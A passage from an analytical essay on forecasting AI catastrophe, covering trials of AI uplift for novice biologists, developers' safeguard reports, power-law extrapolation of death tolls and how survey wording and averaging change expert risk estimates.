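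The trial is evidence against Righetti's higher scenario, at least for models of that time. The scenario requires a gain of ten percentage points among graduates, but a standard 95% interval for the difference between the trial's two groups extends to only about seven points in AI's favour. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were mostly students, worked on separate tasks and did not have to obtain their own materials or set up a laboratory.

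AI helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 people without a biology background answered written questions or completed programming tasks. They were about four times as accurate with AI as without it. About 90% reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted, even though the models' safeguards were on.

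*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviews earlier studies and concludes that none with an internet-only comparison group had found a significant increase in risk. In one of them, a RAND study, 45 people drew up plans for an attack, and those with AI and the internet did not score significantly higher than those with the internet alone.

The laboratory result surprised forecasters too. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The researchers also asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their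 forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which lowers the inferred chance by 2040 from about 4% to 3%.

Parry and colleagues began their survey after o3 had matched the virologists. If passing that test really raised the yearly risk to 1.5%, the new panel's first answer should have been close to that, but it was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline. The two panels had different members and slightly different questions, but the gap suggests that people find a test less alarming once a model has passed it and no disaster has followed. The 19% in the table is therefore better read as experts' prediction of what they would believe than as their current forecast.

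The panel also disagreed widely. The middle half of its first-round answers ranged from 0.005% to 1% a year, or from less than 0.1% to 13% by 2040. The range was much narrower in the second round.

### What developers have found

Developers publish their own assessments in system cards, which accompany a model's release and describe its tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with weaker and stronger safeguards respectively. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It did not think, "with some uncertainty", that the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

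According to Righetti, several companies said in 2025 that their models were close to giving novices this kind of help. A year later, one of them concluded that its model could. That judgement about capability is based on human-run and automated evaluations, which do not show how many novices would succeed in a real laboratory.

Anthropic has changed Fable 5's safeguards several times since June, when it released the model with a system that passes some risky queries to a weaker model. The filters also blocked a lot of harmless biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August the company had cut the number of blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields where the same knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons. The cut leaves less margin for error, but it doesn't show that the filters became less safe, because it was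 aimed at false alarms.

Fable 5.2, released in November, also has biology safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites biomedical research organisations to apply for the less restricted Mythos version. How well this arrangement protects the public depends on how well Anthropic checks applicants, though similar controls already govern who may work with dangerous pathogens.

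OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its September model, handles high-risk requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did, including when the danger lies in the wider context rather than an explicit request. This concerns whether the model will help, but the forecasts depend on how much it could help someone who got past its restrictions.

### Two readings of the evidence

One interpretation is that lack of knowledge was never the main barrier. More than 90% of the novices in the trial failed despite having equipment, materials and eight weeks of paid time, and a capable AI model made no clear difference. An attacker would also have to obtain the materials and work in secret. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues that access to biological knowledge is only one part of what an attack requires. The rarest part may be intent. Even among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, Righetti assumes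 that only about 0.3 in a million would try to make a virus in a given year, and AI does not obviously change that.

The participants' experience fits this reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps. Participants with AI found it less helpful as the weeks passed, and heavy users did no better than light users on the task where the researchers could compare them.

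The other reading is that the barrier is falling faster than trials can measure. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. By December 2026, the newest model participants had used was more than 15 months old. The organiser found the result reassuring about 2025 models, but proposes running a new trial about every six months. The organiser also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what happens outside them.

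The strongest evidence for this second reading comes from the trial's own records. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the notebooks and AI conversations of the participants who had used AI, looking at one core task. The first step was to choose materials, which needed only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of 60 people as choosing correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 went on to use both the right materials and a suitable method, often because the AI had given the others bad advice. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

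If all 60 participants had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate as those who made the right choices, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the study found. But 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed, so a lack of hands-on skill stopped more than half of them. The task was also only one of three that each participant had to complete.

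Researchers also disagree about how hard that skill is to acquire. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that sceptics conflate expert judgement, which takes years to develop, with basic laboratory techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks. The simplest route to misuse, they say, needs only the basic techniques. The trial partly supports them, since 55% of the internet-only group succeeded at one core task that the organisers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But the very low completion rate for all three tasks supports the sceptics.

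AI may also do more of the work itself. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can take the first steps in using specialist biology software, which could reduce the expertise needed to use it. They recommend further tests of what agents can design, so this is an early result and gives little evidence yet about finished work.

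The second reading is right that the 2025 trial doesn't show what current models can do. But nobody has published a comparable trial with current models, so we can't conclude that they give novices a large advantage in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only a small change if somebody repeated the trial, with the success rate with AI reaching 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on biology tests before, but they overestimated how much that progress would help people in the laboratory.

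If a repeat of the study found that a quarter of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with only 5% of the others, the forecasters would change their estimate of the yearly risk of a major outbreak to 0.7%, which works out to about 9% by 2040. If half of the participants succeeded, they would change it to 1.3%, or about 17% by 2040.

The first trial cost $1.9 million, took four people more than a year, and tested only complete beginners. People with some training might gain more from AI because they can recognise bad advice and ask better questions. They also start much closer to being able to cause an epidemic. The METR post calls for trials with teams of experts. Experts would be harder to recruit, and the trials would need closer oversight because a successful team would have done something dangerous.

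## How fast the probability falls as the death toll rises

A person who expects ten thousand deaths at most and a person who fears a million may both think the most likely AI incident is a power failure or cyberattack that kills dozens or hundreds of people. They disagree about the tail of the probability distribution, the rare outcomes with very high death tolls. Saeri and colleagues found a similar pattern among the Delphi experts, who disagreed more about dangerous capabilities and systems with goals of their own, which have no past disasters to count, than about risks with a record, such as cybercrime.

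LEAP's two death thresholds, 50 people and a tenth of humanity, are about seven powers of ten apart. Estimating the chance of ten thousand or a million deaths from the forecasts at those thresholds requires an assumption about how quickly the probability falls as the toll rises.

### A line between two forecasts

The simplest assumption is a power law:

P(X ≥ x) = P(X ≥ x₀) × (x/x₀)⁻ᵃ

X is the toll of the worst incident in a given period, x₀ is a toll whose probability someone has already estimated, and the exponent a sets how steeply the probability falls. Every tenfold rise in the toll multiplies the probability by 10⁻ᵃ. An incident with ten times the deaths is a tenth as likely if a is 1, and about a third as likely if a is 0.5. A power law is a straight line on a graph with powers of ten along both axes.

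The exponent also measures how often harm stops growing. When a is 1, 90% of the incidents that reach any given toll end before reaching ten times that toll. Harm that grows at a steady percentage rate follows this pattern if people have the same chance of stopping it during each tenfold step, whether it has killed a hundred people or a million. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, makes the related point that extreme tolls in epidemics are much less rare than extreme growth rates, because growth compounds.

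For 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 62% for the lower threshold and, for the higher one of about 830 million deaths, 1% with slow AI progress and 5% with rapid progress. Two points are enough to fix the exponent:

- Slow progress: a = log(0.62/0.01) ÷ log(830,000,000/50) ≈ 0.25
- Rapid progress: a = log(0.62/0.05) ÷ log(830,000,000/50) ≈ 0.15

Ten thousand deaths is 200 times the lower threshold, so the chance of an incident that large is 0.62 × 200⁻ᵃ, or about 17% with slow progress and 28% with rapid progress. The table extends the calculation to other tolls and to 2040. The 2040 columns start from inferred figures, including 44% for the lowest threshold, which is the middle of the inferred range.

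| Deaths, at least | By 2050, slow | By 2050, rapid | By 2040, slow | By 2040, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (or $100 billion) | 62% | 62% | 44% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 28% | 11% | 19% |
| 1 million | 5% | 14% | 3% | 9% |
| 10 million | 3% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| A tenth of humanity | 1% | 5% | 0.5% | 3% |

The figures in the middle three rows are all inferred. The national security professionals' median forecast for ten million deaths by 2050 is between 1% and 5%, which fits the slow line but not the rapid one.

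Several steps in this calculation are doubtful, though most have little effect on the result. The 62% also covers costly events with few deaths, and it is an overall forecast, while the 1% and 5% are each conditional on a scenario. Experts would probably have given more than 62% if told to assume rapid progress, and less if told to assume slow progress. If they had given 80% and 45%, the 2050 estimates for ten thousand deaths would become 33% and 13%, and those for a million would hardly change.

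The calculation also takes a shortcut by applying the power law directly to probabilities. A power law describes the expected number of incidents at each size, which is close to the probability of at least one only when both are small. If incidents occur independently, a 62% chance of at least one corresponds to 0.97 expected incidents. Correcting for this raises the 2050 figures to 20% and 32% for ten thousand deaths, and to 6% and 15% for a million.

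The line also joins medians from separate questions. But the most doubtful assumption is that it is straight, which nothing in the survey supports.

### Exponents for wars, terrorism and epidemics

Researchers have measured similar exponents for other causes of mass death, but they report them in different ways. Many give a density exponent, usually written α, which describes how the frequency of incidents with about x deaths falls as x rises. The exceedance probability covers all incidents with x deaths or more, so its exponent, a, is α − 1. Other researchers report a tail parameter ξ, which is 1/a. Comparing LEAP's 0.25 with a published 1.5 without first converting the published figure would give a badly wrong result.

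The study of these patterns began with Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who argued in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, cite a density exponent of about 2 from Richardson and later researchers, which would make *a* about 1. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and found a lower density exponent of 1.53 for those with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, which makes *a* about 0.53.

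*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) used a wider set of 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years and included civilian deaths where historians had counted them. Its ξ of about 1.5 to 1.6 puts *a* between 0.63 and 0.67. The paper's data also allow a rough check without curve-fitting. Conflicts with at least a million deaths came 34 years apart on average, and those with at least ten million came 133 years apart. A tenfold rise in the toll thus made a conflict about four times as rare, which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.6.

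The probability falls much faster with the death toll for terrorist attacks. For attacks since 1968 with at least 12 deaths, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found a density exponent of 2.38, which corresponds to a = 1.38.

The evidence for epidemics is thinner. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, and estimated ξ at 1.62, which makes *a* about 0.62. The standard error on ξ is 0.52, so values of *a* from about 0.5 to 0.9 are all quite plausible. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted the same data starting from a lower death toll and found an exceedance exponent of 0.34.

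| Hazard | Fitted to tolls above | Exceedance exponent a | Share of incidents that end before reaching ten times a given toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, rapid progress (inferred from LEAP) | – | 0.15 | 29% |
| AI, slow progress (inferred from LEAP) | – | 0.25 | 44% |
| Epidemics (Corral) | 33,000 | 0.34 | 55% |
| Interstate wars (Clauset) | 7,061 | 0.53 | 70% |
| Epidemics (Cirillo and Taleb) | 200,000 | 0.62 | 76% |
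| Armed conflicts (Cirillo and Taleb) | 25,000 | 0.67 | 78% |
| Terrorist attacks (Clauset and colleagues) | 12 | 1.38 | 96% |

Both AI curves are much flatter than every historical one. If AI incidents followed the curve for interstate wars, starting from LEAP's 62% chance of at least 50 deaths, the chance of ten thousand deaths by 2050 would be about 4%, the chance of a million about 0.3%, and the chance of losing a tenth of humanity less than 0.01%.

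Conversely, if the panel's 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity is right and tolls follow the curve for wars, the world should expect about 67 AI incidents with at least 50 deaths by 2050, four of them with at least ten thousand. The panel gave only a 62% chance of even one incident with at least 50 deaths. These two forecasts therefore cannot both fit a curve like that of any hazard in the table.

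### Why the AI curve might be flatter

One possible explanation is that AI differs from past hazards. The exponent depends on whether harm becomes easier or harder to stop as it grows, and research on wars suggests how much this matters. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared battle deaths from one year to the next in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. In civil wars, the yearly toll most often stayed the same, and a tenfold or hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall. But the largest civil wars tended to de-escalate, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. In the paper's model, this difference is enough to explain why wars between states averaged about 93,000 battle deaths and civil wars about 21,000, even though civil wars lasted longer.

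Forecasters who expect a low toll in effect think that AI incidents will be like civil wars, in that everyone will work harder to end them as more people die. Those who expect a million deaths think that this won't limit some incidents, such as epidemics.

That could justify a flat curve for some incidents, but hardly for all of them. An exponent of 0.15 means that 71% of incidents that reach a given death toll go on to reach ten times that toll. Infrastructure errors were among the panel's leading causes, and it is hard to see why 71% of power cuts that kill a thousand people would go on to kill ten thousand.

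The other explanation is that respondents did not adjust their answers to the death toll. People find it hard to tell small probabilities apart, and a forecaster who considers a disaster unlikely may write 1% whether it would kill ten million people or 800 million. If the probability fell with the death toll as it does for wars, the answer to LEAP's question about the deaths of a tenth of humanity would have been below 0.01%, and few people would think to write a number that small.

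Other surveys imply steeper curves. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments had put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing about 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Combining those figures with the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, which used a threshold of a million deaths, gives an exponent *a* between 0.6 and 1.1. This is a poor estimate, because the panels were different and the Delphi threshold also counted financial and political harm, but it shows that the exponent can change several-fold depending on whose forecasts are combined.

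Both explanations are probably partly right. The best way to separate them would be to ask the same people about five or six death tolls in one sitting, so that they could see how quickly their probabilities fell as the toll rose.

### Small incidents and large expected tolls

The most likely toll can be very different from the expected number of deaths, which is the average of all possible tolls weighted by their probabilities. A tenfold rise in the toll multiplies the deaths by 10 and the probability by 10⁻ᵃ, so each range of tolls contributes 10¹⁻ᵃ times as many expected deaths as the range below it. Whenever a is below 1, this factor is above 1 and the largest events contribute the most expected deaths, however rare they are. The factor is about 3 for interstate wars and 5.6 for LEAP's slow scenario. For terrorism, where a is 1.38, it is about 0.4, so smaller attacks account for most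 of the deaths.

With slow progress, about 73% of the outcomes with at least 50 deaths have fewer than ten thousand, and these outcomes add only about 540 expected deaths by 2050. The 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity adds at least 8.3 million. With rapid progress, outcomes below ten thousand deaths make up 55% of those with at least 50 and add about 490 expected deaths, while the largest catastrophes add at least 41 million.

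If a deadly AI incident happens by 2050, the median toll of the worst one is about 800 on the slow line and about 4,900 on the rapid one. Even on these unusually flat curves, the toll would probably be below ten thousand. But larger, less likely tolls account for nearly all of the expected deaths, so a government that prepared only for the most likely toll would be ignoring them.

Past epidemics show the same gap between typical and average tolls. The median epidemic in Cirillo and Taleb's list killed 76,000 people, and the average was 4.9 million. The average is unreliable because one more Black Death would change it greatly. A power law with no upper limit and an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite average, but an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive.

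Cirillo and Taleb deal with this limit by transforming each toll Y before they fit the curve:

φ(Y) = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

H is the world's population and L is the smallest toll considered. The transformation barely changes tolls far below H but maps H to infinity, which makes it possible to fit a curve with no upper limit and then convert the result back. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this gives an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. The historical average is too low because the worst possible epidemics are so rare that most have not happened yet.

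For the same reason, a quiet period is weak evidence of safety. Clauset tested whether the scarcity of large wars since 1945 shows that the world has become more peaceful. In simulations where the risk of war stayed constant, lulls at least that long were common, and the present one would have to last about another century before chance became an unlikely explanation. AI systems have been in wide use for only a few years, so the absence of a disaster with thousands of deaths rules out very frequent disasters but is little evidence against rare ones.

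But expected deaths depend almost entirely on the probability of the largest catastrophes, which is the least reliable number in the calculation. If the experts' 1% should have been 0.01%, because they could not tell such small chances apart, the expected toll from these catastrophes would be a hundred times smaller, while the most likely incident would be much the same. This is a good reason not to quote the expected toll as a forecast, though it doesn't make the largest catastrophes safe to ignore.

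### Why there may be no single curve

Seismologists learn about large earthquakes by counting small ones, because the same physical process produces both and a power law links their frequencies. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) applies this reasoning to terrorism, arguing that where a power law holds, we can learn about extremely rare events from common ones. If that were true of AI, the thousands of minor entries in incident databases would help predict a disaster.

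Small and large AI disasters would probably have different causes. Counting the pedestrians hit by self-driving cars, for example, reveals nothing about R, because those crashes don't happen for the same reasons as an engineered epidemic. Even within terrorism, whether the power law holds depends on how attacks are grouped. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) reports that it holds when attacks are separated by type of weapon, though with different exponents, but breaks down when they are separated by region or tactic.

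Researchers also fit these curves only above a minimum toll and over a limited range. Clauset's curve for wars covers 51 of the 95 wars in the data. The terrorism curve covers 547 of 9,101 deadly attacks, the deadliest of which killed 2,749 people. A line from 50 deaths to 830 million extends much further.

Two kinds of disaster could together match both of LEAP's answers for rapid progress, without any smooth curve. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a limited accident that kills at least 50 people, and that the probability of higher tolls falls as steeply as it does for terrorist attacks. Suppose there is also an independent 5% chance of a runaway disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.40 × 0.95, or 62%. But limited accidents would almost never kill ten thousand people, so the chance of at least that many deaths would be about 5%, the same as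 for 830 million.

The line could also bend the other way. Corral found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, describes historical epidemics at least as well as a power law does. Its probabilities fall slowly at first and then increasingly fast. The power law did equally well only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths, and its exponent kept rising as Corral raised the minimum toll, as it would if the data were log-normal. A log-normal curve through LEAP's two points lies above the straight line everywhere between them.

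| Shape of the curve, forecasts for 2050 | 10,000 deaths, slow | 10,000 deaths, rapid | 1 million deaths, slow | 1 million deaths, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 17% | 28% | 5% | 14% |
| Log-normal | 30% | 38% | 10% | 20% |
| Limited accidents and runaway disasters | 1% | 5% | 1% | 5% |

All three shapes are consistent with what the experts said. For ten thousand deaths, the choice of shape changes the estimate more than whether progress is slow or rapid. The third row is an extreme case, since some epidemics and wars would surely kill more than ten thousand people but less than a tenth of humanity. But it comes close to the view of those who think AI will either stay under control or kill nearly everyone.

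Researchers would need a great many past cases to rule out some of these shapes. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, had data on 13,274 deadly attacks. They set aside the attacks of 11 September 2001, fitted several curves to resampled versions of the rest, and estimated that the chance of at least one attack of that size since 1968 had been between 11% and 35%. They could not determine with statistical tests which curve was right. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned their assumption that attacks are independent and come from the same distribution. For AI, there are no undisputed incidents with a thousand deaths to fit a curve to.

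Forecasters without data of their own usually borrow a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to supply a starting estimate. A reference class is hard to choose for AI. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several for human extinction caused by AI more capable than people, and got starting estimates for 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. One compared such AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species. About half of all large animal species died out soon after humans reached them, which suggests a very high risk. But the average falls to about 6% if the class includes all eight living great ape species, seven of which caused no such extinctions, and to 0.1% if it includes all 450 or so primate species.

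Freitas-Groff calls the alternative of extrapolating from AI incidents so far a "tenuous and poor fit". Critics say the whole method of forecasting from comparisons turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps picking the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which one a forecast depends on.

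A forecaster who starts from LEAP's 62% should put the chance of a million deaths by 2050 at less than one in a million if they think the probability of AI incidents falls with the death toll as fast as it does for terrorist attacks. If they think it falls as it does for wars, they should put the chance at about 1 in 300. To reach 5% or more, they have to argue that AI incidents are unlike either terrorist attacks or wars.

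## How questions and panels change the estimates

Two of the surveys appear to contradict each other. The Delphi panel gave AI's dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale of a million deaths by 2030. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a 15.5% chance of such an event by 2031. A disaster with 20,000 times as many deaths therefore looks more likely than the smaller one, even though its deadline is a year earlier and it comes from only one of the Delphi study's 24 risks.

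Both surveys counted $100 billion in damage as an alternative to the deaths, so almost any incident that met the Delphi study's thresholds for deaths or damage would also meet LEAP's. If the two panels had agreed about the future and understood their questions the same way, the Delphi figure would have been lower.

### Why the Delphi figure is higher

The Delphi scale also counted political harms, which LEAP's question left out, and this partly explains the difference. Fear of a permanent dictatorship without much bloodshed would have raised an expert's answer to the Delphi question but not to LEAP's.

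The Delphi experts also estimated the harm from each risk over five years, whereas LEAP's organisers asked about a single event. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it tenfold after a pilot test because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. If a risk costs $10 billion in its first year and the annual cost grows by a little over 35% a year, the total reaches $100 billion in five years. An expert who added up the losses could call that a catastrophe even if no single event came close to the threshold. The change also left a gap between "severe" losses, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which began at $100 billion. Experts who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round it up or down.

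The 21.5% estimate also assumes business as usual. With mitigations, the estimate fell to 12%. An expert who considered the two scenarios equally likely would say about 17%, which is close to LEAP's 15.5%. LEAP's forecasters were predicting what they thought would happen, including whatever governments and companies would do about AI.

The choice between mean and median also matters, because a few very high answers can greatly raise the Delphi study's means but barely move LEAP's medians. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% among 1,321 AI researchers asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone can calculate the Delphi median and compare it with the 21.5% figure.

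The panels differed too. Some of the Delphi experts had volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. LEAP's panel is broader. At its launch in 2025 it included 119 people who worked on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists.

Together, these differences easily account for a gap of six percentage points. It is harder to explain why the Delphi figure isn't far below LEAP's, given the difference in death tolls. Most likely, few of the Delphi experts were thinking mainly of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but for an estimate of 21.5%, that range runs from about 2% to 100%.

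### Thresholds that mix deaths and money

Some questions can be met by either a set number of deaths or a set amount of damage. Dividing the damage threshold by the death threshold gives an implied price for a life, and this price differs by a factor of 20,000 across questions.

| Question or law | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
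| Metaculus, larger AI malfunction | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| California's law on advanced models | 50 (or serious injuries) | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Manifold, AI incident | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Parry and colleagues, human-caused outbreak | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, Delphi study | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

American government agencies value a life at a little over $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a safety rule. At $10 million per death, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which is 200 times LEAP's death threshold but a hundredth of the Delphi study's. The $100 billion threshold is therefore harder to meet than the death threshold in LEAP, but easier in the Delphi study.

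The probability that at least one of two things happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose a question asks for the chance that AI causes either $100 billion in damage or a million deaths. An expert gives the damage a 20% chance and thinks any disaster that killed a million people would also cost at least $100 billion. The expert's answer will be 20%, whether they put the chance of a million deaths at one in ten or one in ten thousand. No later analysis can recover their estimate for deaths, but organisers could get it by asking about deaths and damage separately.

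Harms that have no monetary value are even harder to place on the same scale. Saeri and colleagues concede that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, although both thresholds count as the same level of harm.

### Eighteen risks at ten per cent

Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the risks as independent, because they think catastrophes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks that reached 10% under business as usual were independent, and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

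The risks overlap, as the bioweapon example showed, and even separate risks would share causes such as rapid AI progress, which would make most of them worse. Suppose two futures are equally likely, and each of the 18 risks has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in one and no chance in the other. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is half of 1 − 0.8¹⁸, or 49%, which is lower than if the risks were independent. If all 18 catastrophes could only happen together, it would be 10%. If no two could happen together, it would be the sum of the 18 estimates, or 180%, which is impossible, so some of the risks must overlap or some of the estimates must be wrong.

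Each expert rated only some of the risks, so there may be nobody on the panel who believes a figure close to 85%. An expert who gave 20% for weapons and cyberattacks may never have considered environmental harm, and might have lowered that 20% after seeing what the whole panel's answers implied together. A survey could test this by asking every expert for the chance that at least one of the risks causes a catastrophe.

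### Percentages, odds and scales

The largest known effect of question format comes from an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risks. The Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn's chance of becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

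Neither answer looks like a settled opinion. The lower one makes human extinction through AI 100 times less likely than one person's death by lightning. The experiment also introduced a new format and a list of rare events at the same time. To separate their effects, the Institute would have to show some people rare events expressed as percentages and others common events expressed as odds.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to experts, and the evidence is indirect. Institute staff expected a smaller effect on the tournament's experts, most of whom already had considered views, and on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. Grace and colleagues add that researchers who had thought more about AI risks gave higher figures, which suggests that a list of rare events would not lower their answers drastically. LEAP's experts were also willing to answer below 1%, giving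 0.08% for the loss of a tenth of humanity by 2030 with slow AI progress.

Even a much smaller effect would matter. If odds and examples lowered the LEAP experts' estimate for the same catastrophe by 2050 from 1% to 0.01%, the exponent of the slow-progress curve would rise from 0.25 to about 0.53, the value for wars between states. The unusual flatness of the AI curve, and most of the inferred chance of a million deaths, would then come from the answer format. The 62% for the smallest incidents is less likely to depend on the format, because people have much more practice with probabilities near 50%.

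The number of options on a scale can also affect the answers. People who are unsure tend to spread their probability evenly over the categories they see, which psychologists call partition dependence. The Delphi experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so someone with no idea might have given each level 20, including catastrophe. The panel's 21.5% for catastrophe is suspiciously close to that. The experts did distinguish between risks, since their estimates for other risks were much lower, but a scale with only one level above a thousand deaths might have produced a lower figure for catastrophe.

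### Wording

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned AI researchers to one of three differently worded questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Most of the researchers also divided 100 points among several possible long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What the researchers estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
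|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the third figure should not be higher than the first. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This looks like the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific scenario seems more probable than the general outcome that includes it. A panel asked about a million deaths from a virus engineered with AI could make the same mistake and give a higher figure than a panel asked about a million deaths from AI by any route.

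The last question produced the lowest mean, although "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction and the researchers had to assume that such machines would exist. One plausible reason is that the researchers had to divide 100 points among outcomes that included good ones.

Estimates of timing were even more sensitive to how the question was asked. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues can't say for certain what caused the 69-year gap. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, which may have made full automation seem harder.

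The estimated dates also depended on how the question was worded. Some researchers estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year, and others estimated the year by which that probability would reach a given level. For machines better than people at every task, the 50% date was 34 years away when researchers were given years and 17 years away when they were given probabilities.

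LEAP's results on timing are given at round probabilities (25% and 50%), which is typical of the format that gives earlier dates. If the other format would have doubled the wait here too, the date for a 50% chance would move from 2035 to about 2045. The chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2040 would then be below 31%, down from the 41% to 47% inferred from the original dates. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, and the effect may be smaller for a question with a deadline of 2050.

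### Averages

One of Samotsvety's forecasters, who wavered between 0.2% and 20% for a million deaths from AI in one year, suggested taking the geometric mean, which is 2%. The arithmetic mean is 10.1%. The averaging method can therefore turn one person's uncertainty into a low forecast or a fairly high one.

The same choice arises when organisers combine several people's answers. Samotsvety converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back:

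O = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ)^(1/n), then P = O/(1 + O)

If two forecasters give probabilities of 1% and 50%, the arithmetic mean is 25.5%. The geometric mean of their odds, 1/99 and 1, is about 0.10, which converts to a probability of 9.1%.

Which method to use depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of the two has the right model of the world and nobody can tell which, the arithmetic mean of their 1% and 50% forecasts, 25.5%, is correct. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both are judging similar evidence and each makes errors in either direction. It also stays consistent when new evidence arrives, because a discovery that doubles everyone's odds doubles the combined odds too, which isn't true of the arithmetic mean.

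The drawback of the geometric method is that one very low answer can dominate the result. If the first forecaster said 0.01% instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean would hardly move, but the geometric result would fall to about 1%. An answer of zero would make the combined probability zero whatever the others said, and seven participants in the Institute's 2022 tournament gave zero for extinction through AI. In small groups, even ordinary answers have a large effect. Leaving out Samotsvety's lowest forecast, 1%, would raise its published 9.7% to nearly 15%, while leaving out the highest, 40%, would lower it to 7%.

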